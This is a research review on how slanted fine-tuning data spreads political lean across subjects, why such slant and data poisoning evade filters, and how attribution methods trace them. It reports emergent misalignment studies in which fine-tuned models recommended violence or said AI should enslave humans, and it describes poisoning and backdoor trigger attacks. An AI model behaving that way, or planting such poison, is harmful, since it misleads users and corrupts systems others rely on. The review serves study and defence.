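When a model is trained on slanted answers, the slant can spread to subjects absent from the training data, which researchers call ideological generalisation. Chen and colleagues produced it with openly partisan answers, while Graham and colleagues used small sets of answers that were measured in tone and factually defensible. The leading explanation is that training teaches the model to write like the kind of person who would have given those answers, and such a person has opinions on other subjects too. Experiments on models trained with harmful material support this explanation well, but the evidence from political material is more limited.

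### Economics answers that change views on crime

For their main experiment, Graham and colleagues used a language model to write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 economics questions. The right-leaning answers favour free markets and fiscal restraint. All three sets use dry academic prose and stay on economics, which the team checked with keyword searches and by reading the answers. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set.

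They tested the copies on ten other subjects, including criminal justice, health, history before 1900 and cultural taste. GPT-4.1 was also the judge, rating the political lean of each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). As in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the shift Δ_k on a subject k is the average score after training minus the average score before, so a negative shift is a move to the right. They define breadth as the range of subjects on which the average shift differs significantly from zero.

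Both slanted sets shifted the model in the expected direction on all ten subjects. The team got similar results with sets that a company might commission for its own chatbot.

| Training data | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.19 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.17 |
| Business and finance advice, right-leaning | 62 | −0.14 |
| Business and finance advice, left-leaning | 62 | +0.13 |
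| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.15 |

The workplace set comes closest to ordinary annotator bias. Its answers read as if written by a human-resources consultant who tends to explain individual problems as systemic ones. A company could easily buy such a set without thinking of it as political, yet 50 of its answers had about 90% of the effect of 200 left-leaning economics answers.

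Training on the balanced economics answers also moved the model, by about 0.05 to the right on average. Measured against the copy trained on those answers instead of the original model, the right-leaning set's effect shrinks to about −0.15 and the left-leaning set's grows to about +0.25. The team concludes that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications relative to GPT-4.1's usual answers. Another explanation may be that practice in writing even-handedly pulls a left-leaning model towards the centre.

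The team asked eight open questions 20 times each, most of them about what the model thought of a particular group of people. The original model and the balanced copy never gave an answer that the judge classed as extreme. The copy trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28% of the time, often with hostile generalisations about ethnic or religious groups. The rate was 1% for left-leaning economics and zero for workplace advice. The 28% figure is a rough estimate (95% confidence interval 7% to 48%) because there were only eight questions.

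A second test used 85 prompts, many of which invited extreme right-wing answers. The right-leaning and balanced copies both averaged 0.28 on an extremity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for the original model, so this test can't separate the effect of the slant from the effect of any training on economics.

An ordinary test of ability would not have revealed any of this. Every copy scored within one percentage point of the original on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, except one trained on false claims about food safety, which lost 16.2 points.

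### Five examples in a prompt

To see how much of the shift depends on training, the team compared it with few-shot prompting. They left GPT-4.1 unchanged, put five of the training examples in its instructions and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five random selections of examples. Amplification is the shift from training minus the shift from prompting:

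$$A_k = \Delta_k(\text{trained}) - \Delta_k(\text{prompted})$$

The table shows both shifts. The training figures come from separate runs of the tests, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Tested on | Right-leaning, trained | Right-leaning, prompted | Left-leaning, trained | Left-leaning, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New economics questions | −0.23 | −0.22 | +0.26 | +0.22 |
| Ten other subjects, average | −0.21 | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
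| Criminal justice only | −0.31 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.19 |

On economics, five examples had nearly the same effect as training on 200. On other subjects, five left-leaning examples produced about three quarters of the shift that training did, while five right-leaning examples produced almost none. Nearly all the amplification from training was therefore on the right, perhaps because GPT-4.1 already leans left and a few examples are not enough to overcome that.

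Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as a low-compute way to preview the direction in which training will shift a model. Their figures support this for left-leaning economics, but not for right-leaning economics, where the preview predicted almost no change on other subjects except for a move to the left on criminal justice. The preview also failed to reproduce the broad misbehaviour that another team had caused by training a model on insecure computer code. A worrying preview is a good reason to examine a dataset, but the dataset may still be unsafe if the preview shows no problem.

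### Does the model learn a character?

People's opinions on different subjects tend to be related. In the text used for pretraining, someone who argues for lower taxes is probably more likely than average to argue for longer prison sentences, and a model must learn this connection to predict such text well. Training that makes right-leaning economics answers more probable can then change only what the model writes about economics, or it can strengthen a general tendency to write like someone on the right, which affects other subjects too. Soligo and colleagues (2026), whom Graham's team cites, found that models learn the general change more easily.

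Most of the evidence for this account comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of harmful material makes it behave badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with code containing security flaws. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to code. In 20% of its answers, it did things like recommend violence or assert that AI should enslave humans, which the original model never did. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

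The same code had no such effect when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, so the flaws can't be the whole cause. The researchers hypothesize that the implied intent matters, since giving insecure code to an unsuspecting user is malicious in a way that supplying it for a lesson is not. They still describe the cause as an open question.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to become active on a recognisable kind of text. They compared the model before and after training on bad advice and found ten features that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Strengthening the most effective one, which they named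 "toxic persona", made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the trained models behave better. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that had learned to give bad advice.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar result. It identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before any harmful training and were common to four unrelated kinds of it. Blocking these directions during training reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the harmful training produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of cases. Because these experiments changed the model's activity and observed the result, they are much stronger evidence than a correlation.

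However, the character a model adopts is not always consistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful material. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, but others behaved harmfully while describing themselves as aligned AI systems. The second result is hard to explain if training simply teaches a model to play a villain who is aware of being one.

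### Country music and sports teams

Nobody appears to have traced the spread of political slant to a persona feature in this way, and Graham and colleagues leave it to future work. Their experiments with musical taste offer indirect support. They wrote 100 questions about music and answered them first as a conservative, working-class American who likes country music, then as a progressive who likes pop, indie and hip-hop. Averaged over the same ten subjects, the first set of answers shifted GPT-4.1 by about −0.22 and the second by about +0.15, roughly as much as answers about taxes did. A liking for country music doesn't logically imply an opinion on crime, as an opinion on economics might, so the likeliest link is the sort of person who has both the taste and the opinion.

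Another set, which imitated a snobbish admirer of classical music, moved the model to the right on personal relationships but to the left on the environment and on politics outside the West. The team points out that a snobbish music professor has no obvious place on the political right. This mixed result fits a particular character better than a simple left–right scale.

Training on sports preferences gave a different result. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name favourite teams from coastal American states and another to name favourite teams from the South, with just under 100 examples each. He expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the southern copy more conservative, and preregistered nine political questions to test this.

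Both copies' answers differed from the original model's in mostly the same way. Both supported gun rights more strongly than the original did, and both supported abortion. Terry concludes that the results falsify his hypothesis. He suggests that the copies may simply have learned to express opinions, which the original usually declined to do, or that training may have made them less coherent. When he asked the copies to explain their most unusual ratings, they often contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense.

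This experiment shows that training on a trivial subject can disturb a model's political answers, but not that the model worked out the politics of a typical fan. The music answers may have worked when the team names didn't because they contained full sentences with an attitude and a voice, whereas a team's name gives little information about who supports it.

### Neurons shared between political subjects

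A model might also contain a general political tendency that isn't attached to any character. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for one among individual neurons, the small units that make up much of a language model. Using Chen and colleagues' IdeoINST data, they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of a model on each of six subjects. They had both copies process the same text and measured how differently each neuron responded:

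$$D_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_i^{\text{right}}(t) - a_i^{\text{left}}(t)\right)^2}$$

T is the number of answer tokens, and a_i(t) is the activity of neuron i at token t. The team selected about 5% of neurons as political. Most of these (4.35% of all neurons) stood out on all six subjects, and the team called them general political neurons. The other 0.65% were specific to a subject.

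The researchers then copied the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning copy into the original Llama-3.1-8B while it wrote its answers, which moved to the right on all the subjects. Copying the activity of subject-specific neurons mainly affected answers on that subject. The pattern was the same in three other models from the Llama and Qwen families.

If the general neurons carry the slant from one subject to another, freezing them during training should reduce the spread. Zhang and colleagues report that it did, by 20% on average. For Llama-3.1-8B, that figure seems to be the average fall in points on their measure of spread, from 0.63 to 0.42, which is a reduction of about a third. The benefit ranged from roughly half when the training data concerned crime to 8% when it concerned science. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen neurons did not help.

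Well over half of the spread remained, so the general neurons explain only part of it. The experiment also can't show whether the neurons represent a kind of person, a political position or just the vocabulary of one side. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had to label every answer left or right, so it may have counted small changes in wording as changes in position.

### Style, judges and the word "right"

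Slant may spread from one political subject to another for simpler reasons than a learned character, and one of these is style. A model trained on dry academic prose may write about crime in the same style, which may change the content of its answers or only how they are rated. Graham and colleagues tested this by rewriting the economics answers in the friendly tone of an ordinary chatbot without changing their substance. The average shift shrank from about −0.20 to −0.13 for the right-leaning set and from +0.19 to +0.16 for the left-leaning one. Extreme answers to the open questions fell from 28% to 2% for the right-leaning set.

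Their food-safety data shows the effect of style more directly. One set gave accurate advice in the style of a wellness magazine, with frequent mentions of purity and contamination. The model trained on it became more credulous about health, religion and even architecture. When users described dangerous delusions, its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58, where 1 means fully opposing the delusion. But its credulity rating also rose by 0.27 on questions about hobbies and games, a control on which the team expected no change, so some of the measured change was probably just in tone.

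The second alternative is that the judge, GPT-4.1, misrated the answers. It was rating copies of itself, and it may classify academic prose as conservative. To rule this out, the team wrote 159 questions with one right-coded and one left-coded option, which the copies answered with a single letter. The copy trained on right-leaning economics chose the left-coded option 23% of the time, the balanced copy 60% and the left-leaning copy 84%.

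The models answered with a letter, which has no tone and which no judge rated, so neither the judge nor the style of the answers can account for these differences. The chatbot-style copies, at 27% and 83%, differed in their choices almost as much as the academic ones. This suggests that a friendlier tone mostly softens how a model expresses its lean and does little to reduce the lean itself. The test still depends on how the researchers decided which options count as left.

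In another forced-choice test, the team asked the models about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. The original model chose "right" over "left" 44.5% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the copy trained on right-leaning economics and 36.1% for the left-leaning one. A learned character can't easily explain this difference, because conservatives presumably don't turn right more often than other people. Some of the spread must therefore come from associations between words, although the effect was small and didn't extend to east and west.

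### Weaker effects in other tests

The effect was much smaller in the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Training on right-leaning economics shifted the judge's ratings by −0.04, and training on left-leaning economics shifted them by +0.09. Balanced answers shifted them by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning answers did, so the ratings provide no evidence that the right-leaning content had an effect of its own. In the forced-choice test, however, the right-leaning copy chose left-coded options 21% of the time, compared with 32% for the balanced copy and 39% for the original model. The training method also differed from the one used for GPT-4.1, and the shift grew with heavier training, which may explain part of the gap between the models.

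The team also used OpinionQA, a set of 1,506 questions from Pew surveys, to compare the models' answers with those of Americans. They calculated how closely a model's answers matched those of Democrats and of Republicans, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and subtracted the Republican score from the Democratic one. The original model's result was +0.05, slightly closer to Democrats. Training on right-leaning economics reduced this to +0.01, and training on left-leaning economics raised it to +0.07.

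The change to +0.01 came from the match with Republicans, which rose from 0.66 to 0.70 while the match with Democrats stayed at 0.71. So on ordinary survey questions, right-leaning training made GPT-4.1 about equally close to both parties. The changes varied by subject. The right-leaning and left-leaning copies differed by 0.24 on guns in a 2020 survey, but hardly differed on trust in science.

Mixing in other data weakened the right-leaning set's effect more than the left-leaning set's. When the team added 200 generic examples on topics such as programming and productivity to the 200 economics answers, the left-leaning set kept about half its effect (+0.10) and still shifted all ten subjects significantly. The right-leaning set's effect fell to −0.02 and remained significant only on the environment and on science and technology. The researchers attribute this difference to GPT-4.1's existing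 lean, which dilution helps to restore. Chen and colleagues still saw a substantial shift when they diluted the slanted data far more, but they used 1,000 openly partisan answers.

Dilution may also hide a change without removing it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which models trained on diluted data passed general tests for emergent misalignment but still misbehaved on prompts resembling their training examples. If political slant works the same way, a model trained on the mixed economics data could look balanced on most subjects but still lean right on questions that resemble its economics training examples.

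Language models wrote all of these economics, music and workplace answers, so the results may not apply to answers written by human annotators. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that training on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while training on model-written requests and answers based on the same documents did. The format changed along with the writer, so either could explain the difference. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI likewise found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the trained model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Model-written answers may spread a slant more readily because their voice is more consistent than that of a group of human annotators. No published study seems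 to have tested this with political answers.

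## Why is ideological slant hard to detect in training data?

Most filters for training data assess one example at a time, but slant often shows only across many examples. The people and models that judge the examples also disagree about what is slanted. Filters designed to catch poisoned data look for unusual text, so they can miss a well-written opinion.

### One answer is weak evidence

Either of the answers about gun laws described earlier would pass a check for errors or abuse, because its slant lies only in the facts it selects. Suppose a balanced group of writers opens 50% of its answers about gun laws with public-health statistics, and a slanted group opens 70% that way. If a developer has one such answer and starts by assuming that either group is equally likely to have written it, the probability that it came from the slanted group rises from 50% to only 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or 58%,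 which is a poor reason to delete it.

A hundred answers give much better evidence. The balanced group would open about 50 of them with these statistics, give or take 5, so 70 would be very unlikely by chance. But the developer still wouldn't know which answers to delete, because the balanced group would also have opened about 50 that way.

A small change of emphasis can also turn information into argument. Ceron and colleagues give the example of a text about a country's tax system, which may seem purely informative until a slight change draws attention to the system's inefficiencies. They say even experts struggle to tell non-political text from political text that favours no side.

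### How far do people agree?

To test their classifiers, Ceron and colleagues had two people label 200 documents from Olmo's pretraining data. For each of eight policy issues, the two recorded whether a document supported the policy, opposed it or was neutral. The team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of documents on which the two people agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance if each had assigned labels at random in the same proportions they actually used. Kappa averaged 0.65 over the eight issues, ranging from 0.48 for restrictive financial policy to 0.89 for environmental protection.

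About 80% of the final labels were neutral, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on roughly 66% of documents. A kappa of 0.65 then corresponds to agreement on about 88% of documents and disagreement on about 12%. That disagreement is large compared with the roughly 20% of documents that took a position on a typical issue.

The paper describes this level of agreement as good for a subjective task, but the task was easier than judging slant in general because the labellers had a named policy to consider. One of them was also an author of the paper with long experience of such work. Their disagreement limits how well any test can measure a filter's accuracy, since another careful person would change some of the labels treated as correct.

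Reviewers' own politics may affect what they notice. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) reports Messer's (2025) finding that people regard slanted text from a language model as more objective when it matches their views. A review team that shares the writers' politics is therefore likely to overlook some of the slant. A more basic difficulty, according to Aldahoul and colleagues, is that there is no agreed definition of political neutrality to measure slant against.

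### What classifiers miss

A classifier's recall is the share of slanted documents that it identifies, and its precision is the share of the documents it flags as slanted that are slanted. Ceron and colleagues measured both for their pair of language models on 2,923 American news articles and a smaller set of web documents. Two experts had labelled the news articles, and a third person had adjudicated them.

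| Test set | Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Left-leaning | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| News articles | Neutral | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| News articles | Right-leaning | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Web documents | Left-leaning | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Web documents | Right-leaning | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The classifiers missed 41% of the left-leaning news articles and 25% of the right-leaning ones. They did better on the web documents, but the team had kept only documents whose positions were all left-leaning or all right-leaning and left out neutral ones. Neither set contained instruction data, so the classifiers' accuracy on requests and answers is unknown.

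A filter with uneven recall can itself create a slant. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 left-leaning and 1,000 right-leaning examples, and a developer deletes everything the classifiers flag. If recall is the same as on the news articles, 410 left-leaning and 250 right-leaning examples remain, a ratio of 1.6 to 1.

The instructions asked these models to consider partisan vocabulary, political positions and what a text emphasises or omits. Omission is the hardest to judge, because the missing facts are not in the text. The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. GPT-5.4-mini's average F1 score on the news articles was 0.74 with one version and 0.49 with another.

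Published accuracy figures can also depend on information that instruction data lacks. Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, asked GPT-4o to classify news articles and YouTube videos as liberal, neutral or conservative. They first gave it only the title, then added the name of the source and 12 labelled examples.

| Dataset | Title only | Title, source and 12 examples |
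|---|---|---|
| YouTube videos | 64% | 74% |
| Ad Fontes news articles | 69% | 87% |
| AllSides news articles | 50% | 87% |

Much of the improvement on the news articles came from the source. A simple neural network given only the source's name reached 69% on AllSides, well above GPT-4o's result from titles. GPT-4o changed its label for one title about Donald Trump's political standing from neutral to liberal when CNN was given as the source. This may be a sensible guess about the article, but it doesn't detect slant in the words. A request-answer pair usually has no outlet's name attached, but it contains more text than a headline, so the results for titles alone may be too pessimistic.

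### Filters with a lean of their own

Developers often use language models to filter training data because people can't read millions of examples. *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on sets of three news articles about the same event, one each from the left, centre and right. GPT-3.5 labelled about 60% of the left-leaning articles as centrist, and made this mistake less often with right-leaning ones. The paper concludes that GPT-3.5 leaned left and therefore mistook left-leaning articles for centrist ones.

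Another explanation is that the left-leaning articles were harder to classify. Lin and colleagues note that the slant in these articles usually appeared late in the text. The newer models that Ceron and colleagues used also missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, which fits either explanation.

GPT-3.5 also seemed to miss slant in its own writing. When Lin and colleagues had it continue news articles and then classify the continuations, it labelled about 70% of them centrist. When they instead labelled each continuation by matching it to the most similar of three real articles on the event, only about 15% were centrist. The matching method also makes errors, but the gap suggests that developers who use the same model to write and screen answers may miss slant. GPT-3.5's labels came closer to the matching results when the team gave it the three real articles for comparison.

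Party names can change how a model labels otherwise identical text. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and attached the name of one of four parties, or none. They asked four models from OpenAI and Meta whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral about immigration. The Greens' name made a positive label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and the far-right Freedom Party's name made a negative label 17.2 points more likely.

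Human coders in an earlier experiment had also reacted to those two parties, but not to the two centrist ones. The models also gave more positive labels to statements with the centre-left party's name. A party's name can help clarify a vague statement, but a filter that relies on it may flag a balanced answer because it mentions a party and pass a one-sided answer that mentions none.

A filter's overall accuracy can hide a political bias. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) instructed models to adopt politically extreme personas and then identify hate speech. With Llama-3.1-70B, average accuracy on general hate speech was 78.0% without a persona and 78.3% with one. The team also tested personas on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups and that human annotators had all labelled hateful. Left-wing personas flagged 70% of the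 attacks on liberals, while right-wing personas flagged 51%. For attacks on right-wingers, the figures were 63% for left-wing personas and 76% for right-wing ones.

The personas were extreme by design, so a model with no persona would probably show smaller gaps. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, left-wing personas flagged more attacks on every group. Both results show why developers should measure a filter's errors separately for each political side.

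Using several models doesn't solve the problem if they lean the same way. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* found that most of the seven models it tested favoured Democratic perspectives. To reduce this risk, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) chose its judges partly for their political differences. *PoliticsBench* used three judges that its own tests had placed at different points on the political spectrum, and they agreed closely (kappa of 0.84 to 0.91). Yet their average score for a response written to be balanced was +15.5, on the liberal side of the scale. This was only one response, and it may have leaned slightly left, but the judges' agreement can't show whether it did.

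Model judges are more dependable for some comparisons. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to compare models' answers to matching questions about two countries. Its main conclusions stayed the same with a second judge from another company, and hiding the countries' names changed the scores only slightly. A judge comparing two answers only has to decide whether the treatment differs, so it doesn't need a fixed idea of neutrality, but someone screening instruction data rarely has a matching answer to compare.

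Training a classifier on human labels is an alternative to asking a general-purpose model. Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, found that people and models differ systematically in how they label slant in news, and that a small model they trained on labelled articles came closest to the human labels. Ceron and colleagues, however, chose larger general-purpose models because their trained models reached F1 scores of only 0.50 and 0.59.

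### How outlier filters work

Developers can also use filters built to catch poisoned data. Most of these filters look for outliers. They score each example by how unusual it is, and the developer deletes every example that scores above a chosen cutoff. This works only if poisoned examples are more unusual than ordinary ones.

A filter can compare how often each word appears in the dataset and in a trusted collection, then flag examples containing words that are much more common in the dataset. This can expose an odd trigger word, but slanted answers about gun laws contain the same words as honest ones, such as "firearms", "children" and "rights".

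Another way is to measure how well a language model predicts the text. Perplexity is the training loss L of an answer, averaged over its T tokens and converted back from logarithms:

$$\text{PPL}(x, y) = e^{L(x, y)/T}$$

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. A value of 10 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Garbled text has a high perplexity and fluent text a low one, whatever opinion it expresses. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), Chaudhari and colleagues found an average perplexity of 7.8 for their biased answers and 14.1 for ordinary answers in the same training set. A filter that deleted the answers with the highest perplexity would have removed mostly ordinary ones.

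Filtering by loss during training has a similar weakness. Wan and colleagues had some success with it against wrongly labelled examples, provided they applied it early. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested it against an attack that used refusals to introduce bias, with 1% of 10,000 examples poisoned. Deleting the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples, slightly less than the 50% expected from deleting half at random.

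Filtering by perplexity or loss may also affect the two political sides unequally. A model that already leans left probably predicts left-leaning answers more easily. Right-leaning answers would then get higher scores, and the filter would delete more of them. Nobody appears to have tested this on instruction data.

A filter can also use a model's internal representation of each example, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists, and the filter flags examples that lie far from the rest or form a separate cluster. It can miss slanted answers about abortion because they share a subject and most of their vocabulary with other answers about abortion, and so lie close to them.

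General-purpose anomaly detectors also mostly missed the poisoned examples in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper on data theft. Three detectors flagged the 2% they rated most unusual in a dataset of 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples. Flagging 2% at random would find about two of the poisoned examples, but most versions of the detectors found none. The poison was not political, but like slanted answers, it consisted of ordinary-looking answers on the dataset's own subject.

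Filters can catch most poisoned examples when the poison leaves a measurable trace. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested filters on 19 poisoned collections of images and text. The paper's own filter did best, finding 98.4% of the poisoned examples on average and wrongly flagging 5.4% of the clean ones. Three others found between 7% and 47%. A filter can check whether a picture fits its caption, but a political answer has nothing comparable to check it against.

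Openly partisan text is fairly easy to find, as GPT-4's labels for IdeoINST showed, but subtler material is harder to detect. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that planted sentiment survived all eleven dataset-level defences they tested, although some of those defences stopped ordinary, overt poisoning.

### Three false alarms for every hit

Even a fairly accurate filter makes many mistakes when slanted examples are rare. Suppose 2% of the pairs in a dataset of 52,000, the size of Alpaca, are slanted, and the filter catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

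The dataset has 1,040 slanted pairs. The filter catches 832 of them and misses 208. It also flags 5% of the remaining 50,960 pairs, which is 2,548. The developer therefore has 3,380 flagged pairs, and only about one in four is slanted. With q for the slanted share of the dataset, R for recall and f for the false alarm rate, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{qR}{qR + (1 - q)f}$$

The table shows how the result changes with the filter's accuracy.

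| Slanted pairs caught | False alarm rate | Pairs flagged | Slanted pairs among them | Slanted pairs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 3,380 | 832 (25%) | 208 |
| 59% | 5% | 3,162 | 614 (19%) | 426 |
| 80% | 14% | 7,966 | 832 (10%) | 208 |
| 80% | 1% | 1,342 | 832 (62%) | 208 |

Ceron and colleagues measured a recall of 59% for left-leaning news, and their classifiers labelled 14% of neutral news articles left or right. The false alarm rate should be much lower on instruction data, because most of it has nothing to do with politics. The classifiers flagged only 2.6% of Olmo 3's instruction examples in total, but some of those may have been false alarms. The high precision on news articles doesn't rule this out, because about 61% of those articles were slanted, which left far fewer neutral examples to flag by mistake than in instruction data.

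A developer who deletes everything flagged in the first case loses 2,548 acceptable pairs. Many of them probably concern politics, since a filter is more likely to wrongly flag a balanced answer about abortion than a recipe. The model would then have fewer balanced political answers to learn from.

Alternatively, people could read the flagged pairs. At two minutes each, 3,380 pairs would take about 113 hours, which most companies could manage. At the same rates, a dataset of Olmo 3's size would produce about 140,000 flagged pairs and take more than 4,600 hours to read. The readers would also disagree about some of the pairs, and they would never see the slanted pairs the filter missed.

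### What poison and annotator bias offer a detector

Deliberate poison is usually concentrated on a target, such as a single task in the experiments by Sun and colleagues. They argue that poisoned examples without a trigger word are indistinguishable from ordinary ones. That may be true of each example alone, but a developer can search for what examples with the same target have in common.

Yan and colleagues planted 52 hostile examples about Joe Biden, which made up only 0.1% of the dataset. If the dataset also contained 100 honest examples about him, a developer who collected everything about Biden would easily notice that about a third of it was hostile.

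Ideological slant is hard to detect because the developer doesn't know which subject to check. A developer could compare the data on each of 1,000 subjects with a trusted collection, but a statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 50 subjects even if nobody had tampered with the data. Someone would then have to read the examples on each flagged subject.

Annotator bias is usually too thinly spread to produce such a cluster, but it is tied to particular people. If the dataset records who wrote each answer, a developer can examine one person's answers together, and 100 of them can reveal a habit that would be invisible in a single answer. Geva and colleagues were able to recognise prolific writers from their text, which suggests that such habits are consistent enough to measure.

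Comparing annotators is fair only if they answer similar requests. Otherwise, someone who happened to receive more questions about police violence might look slanted because of the assignment. The comparison also can't reveal a slant that the whole group shares, as Ferrara and colleagues showed for ratings.

When one language model writes most of the answers, there are no individual annotators to compare. Knowing that GPT-4.1 wrote an answer wouldn't help Olmo's developers separate the slanted answers from the rest. They could compare its answers with other companies' models' answers to the same requests, but that wouldn't reveal a slant that all the models share.

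## Can slant or poison be traced once a model has been trained?

A developer that misses slanted examples before training can still look for their effects afterwards. Researchers have had some success finding poison that makes a model repeat the same words on one kind of task. A general political lean is easier to measure, but no published study appears to have traced one to particular instruction examples.

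The available methods need different things, which largely determines who can use them.

| Method | What it needs | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating which training examples caused an answer | The training data, the model's parameters and an example of the suspect behaviour | The developer, or anyone if the model and data are public |
| Listing what preference data rewards | The data and a model with accessible parameters | The developer, or anyone if the data is public |
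| Comparing internal activity before and after tuning | The parameters of both versions | The developer, or anyone if both versions are public |
| Comparing outputs before and after tuning | Queries to both versions and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one | The developer, or a customer or auditor with access to both versions |
| Questioning the model | Access to the model and, for behaviour with a trigger, a good guess at the topic | Anyone |

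### Tracing an answer to its examples

Data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour. The direct way is to leave out one example, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Testing every example this way in a dataset the size of Alpaca would take 52,000 training runs.

Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation. They estimate how the loss on a test answer would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, give the standard formula. With z for the training example, q for the test request and its answer, and ε for the extra weight,

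$$I(z, q) = \frac{dL(q)}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian H describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change, averaged over the training data. Its inverse converts one example's gradient into an estimate of how the parameters would change if that example had more weight in training. A negative result means giving z more weight would make the test answer more probable.

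Suppose a model had a single parameter, with a gradient of 2 for training example z, a gradient of 3 for q and a Hessian of 4. The influence of z on q is −(3 × 2)/4, or −1.5. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, each has a weight of 1/1,000, so removing z would raise the loss on q by about 0.0015. An investigator calculates the influence of every training example, ranks them and inspects those at the top.

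For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has about 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *TuCo* (2025) mentions work on models with up to 52 billion parameters, but notes that the approach doesn't directly extend to models tuned by online reinforcement learning. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models.

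Li and colleagues tested three approximations on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model on 20 harmful examples mixed with ordinary ones from Alpaca. For each harmful answer the model gave, they checked whether the top-ranked training example was one of the 20. They also tried a simpler method, representation similarity, which ranks training examples by how closely their internal representations resemble that of the answer.

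| Method | Llama 2, 50% harmful | Llama 2, 8% harmful | Mistral, 50% harmful | Mistral, 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions (three versions) | 92.5–95% | 0.1–7.3% | 82.5–92.5% | 10–21.2% |
| Representation similarity | 97.5% | 97.7% | 100% | 96% |

Influence functions failed when harmful examples were rare, which is the realistic case. Similarity matching almost always found at least one harmful example, but when 8% of the data was harmful, its top matches included only 51% of the harmful examples for Llama 2 and 16% for Mistral. Deleting those matches would have left much of the harmful data in place.

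In another test, the team planted five triggers and searched for the training examples that shared a trigger with the test request. With similarity, the top match was correct at least 95% of the time, compared with 16% to 43% with influence functions. Because the test request already contained the trigger, the result shows that a developer who has caught a model misbehaving may be able to find the source. It does not show that either method would reveal the misbehaviour in the first place.

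Similarity may also work less well for political slant, since answers on opposite sides of a subject can have similar representations.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that attribution gets harder when many examples teach the same thing. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents ranked at the top fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for a method called TRAK, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for another, EK-FAC.

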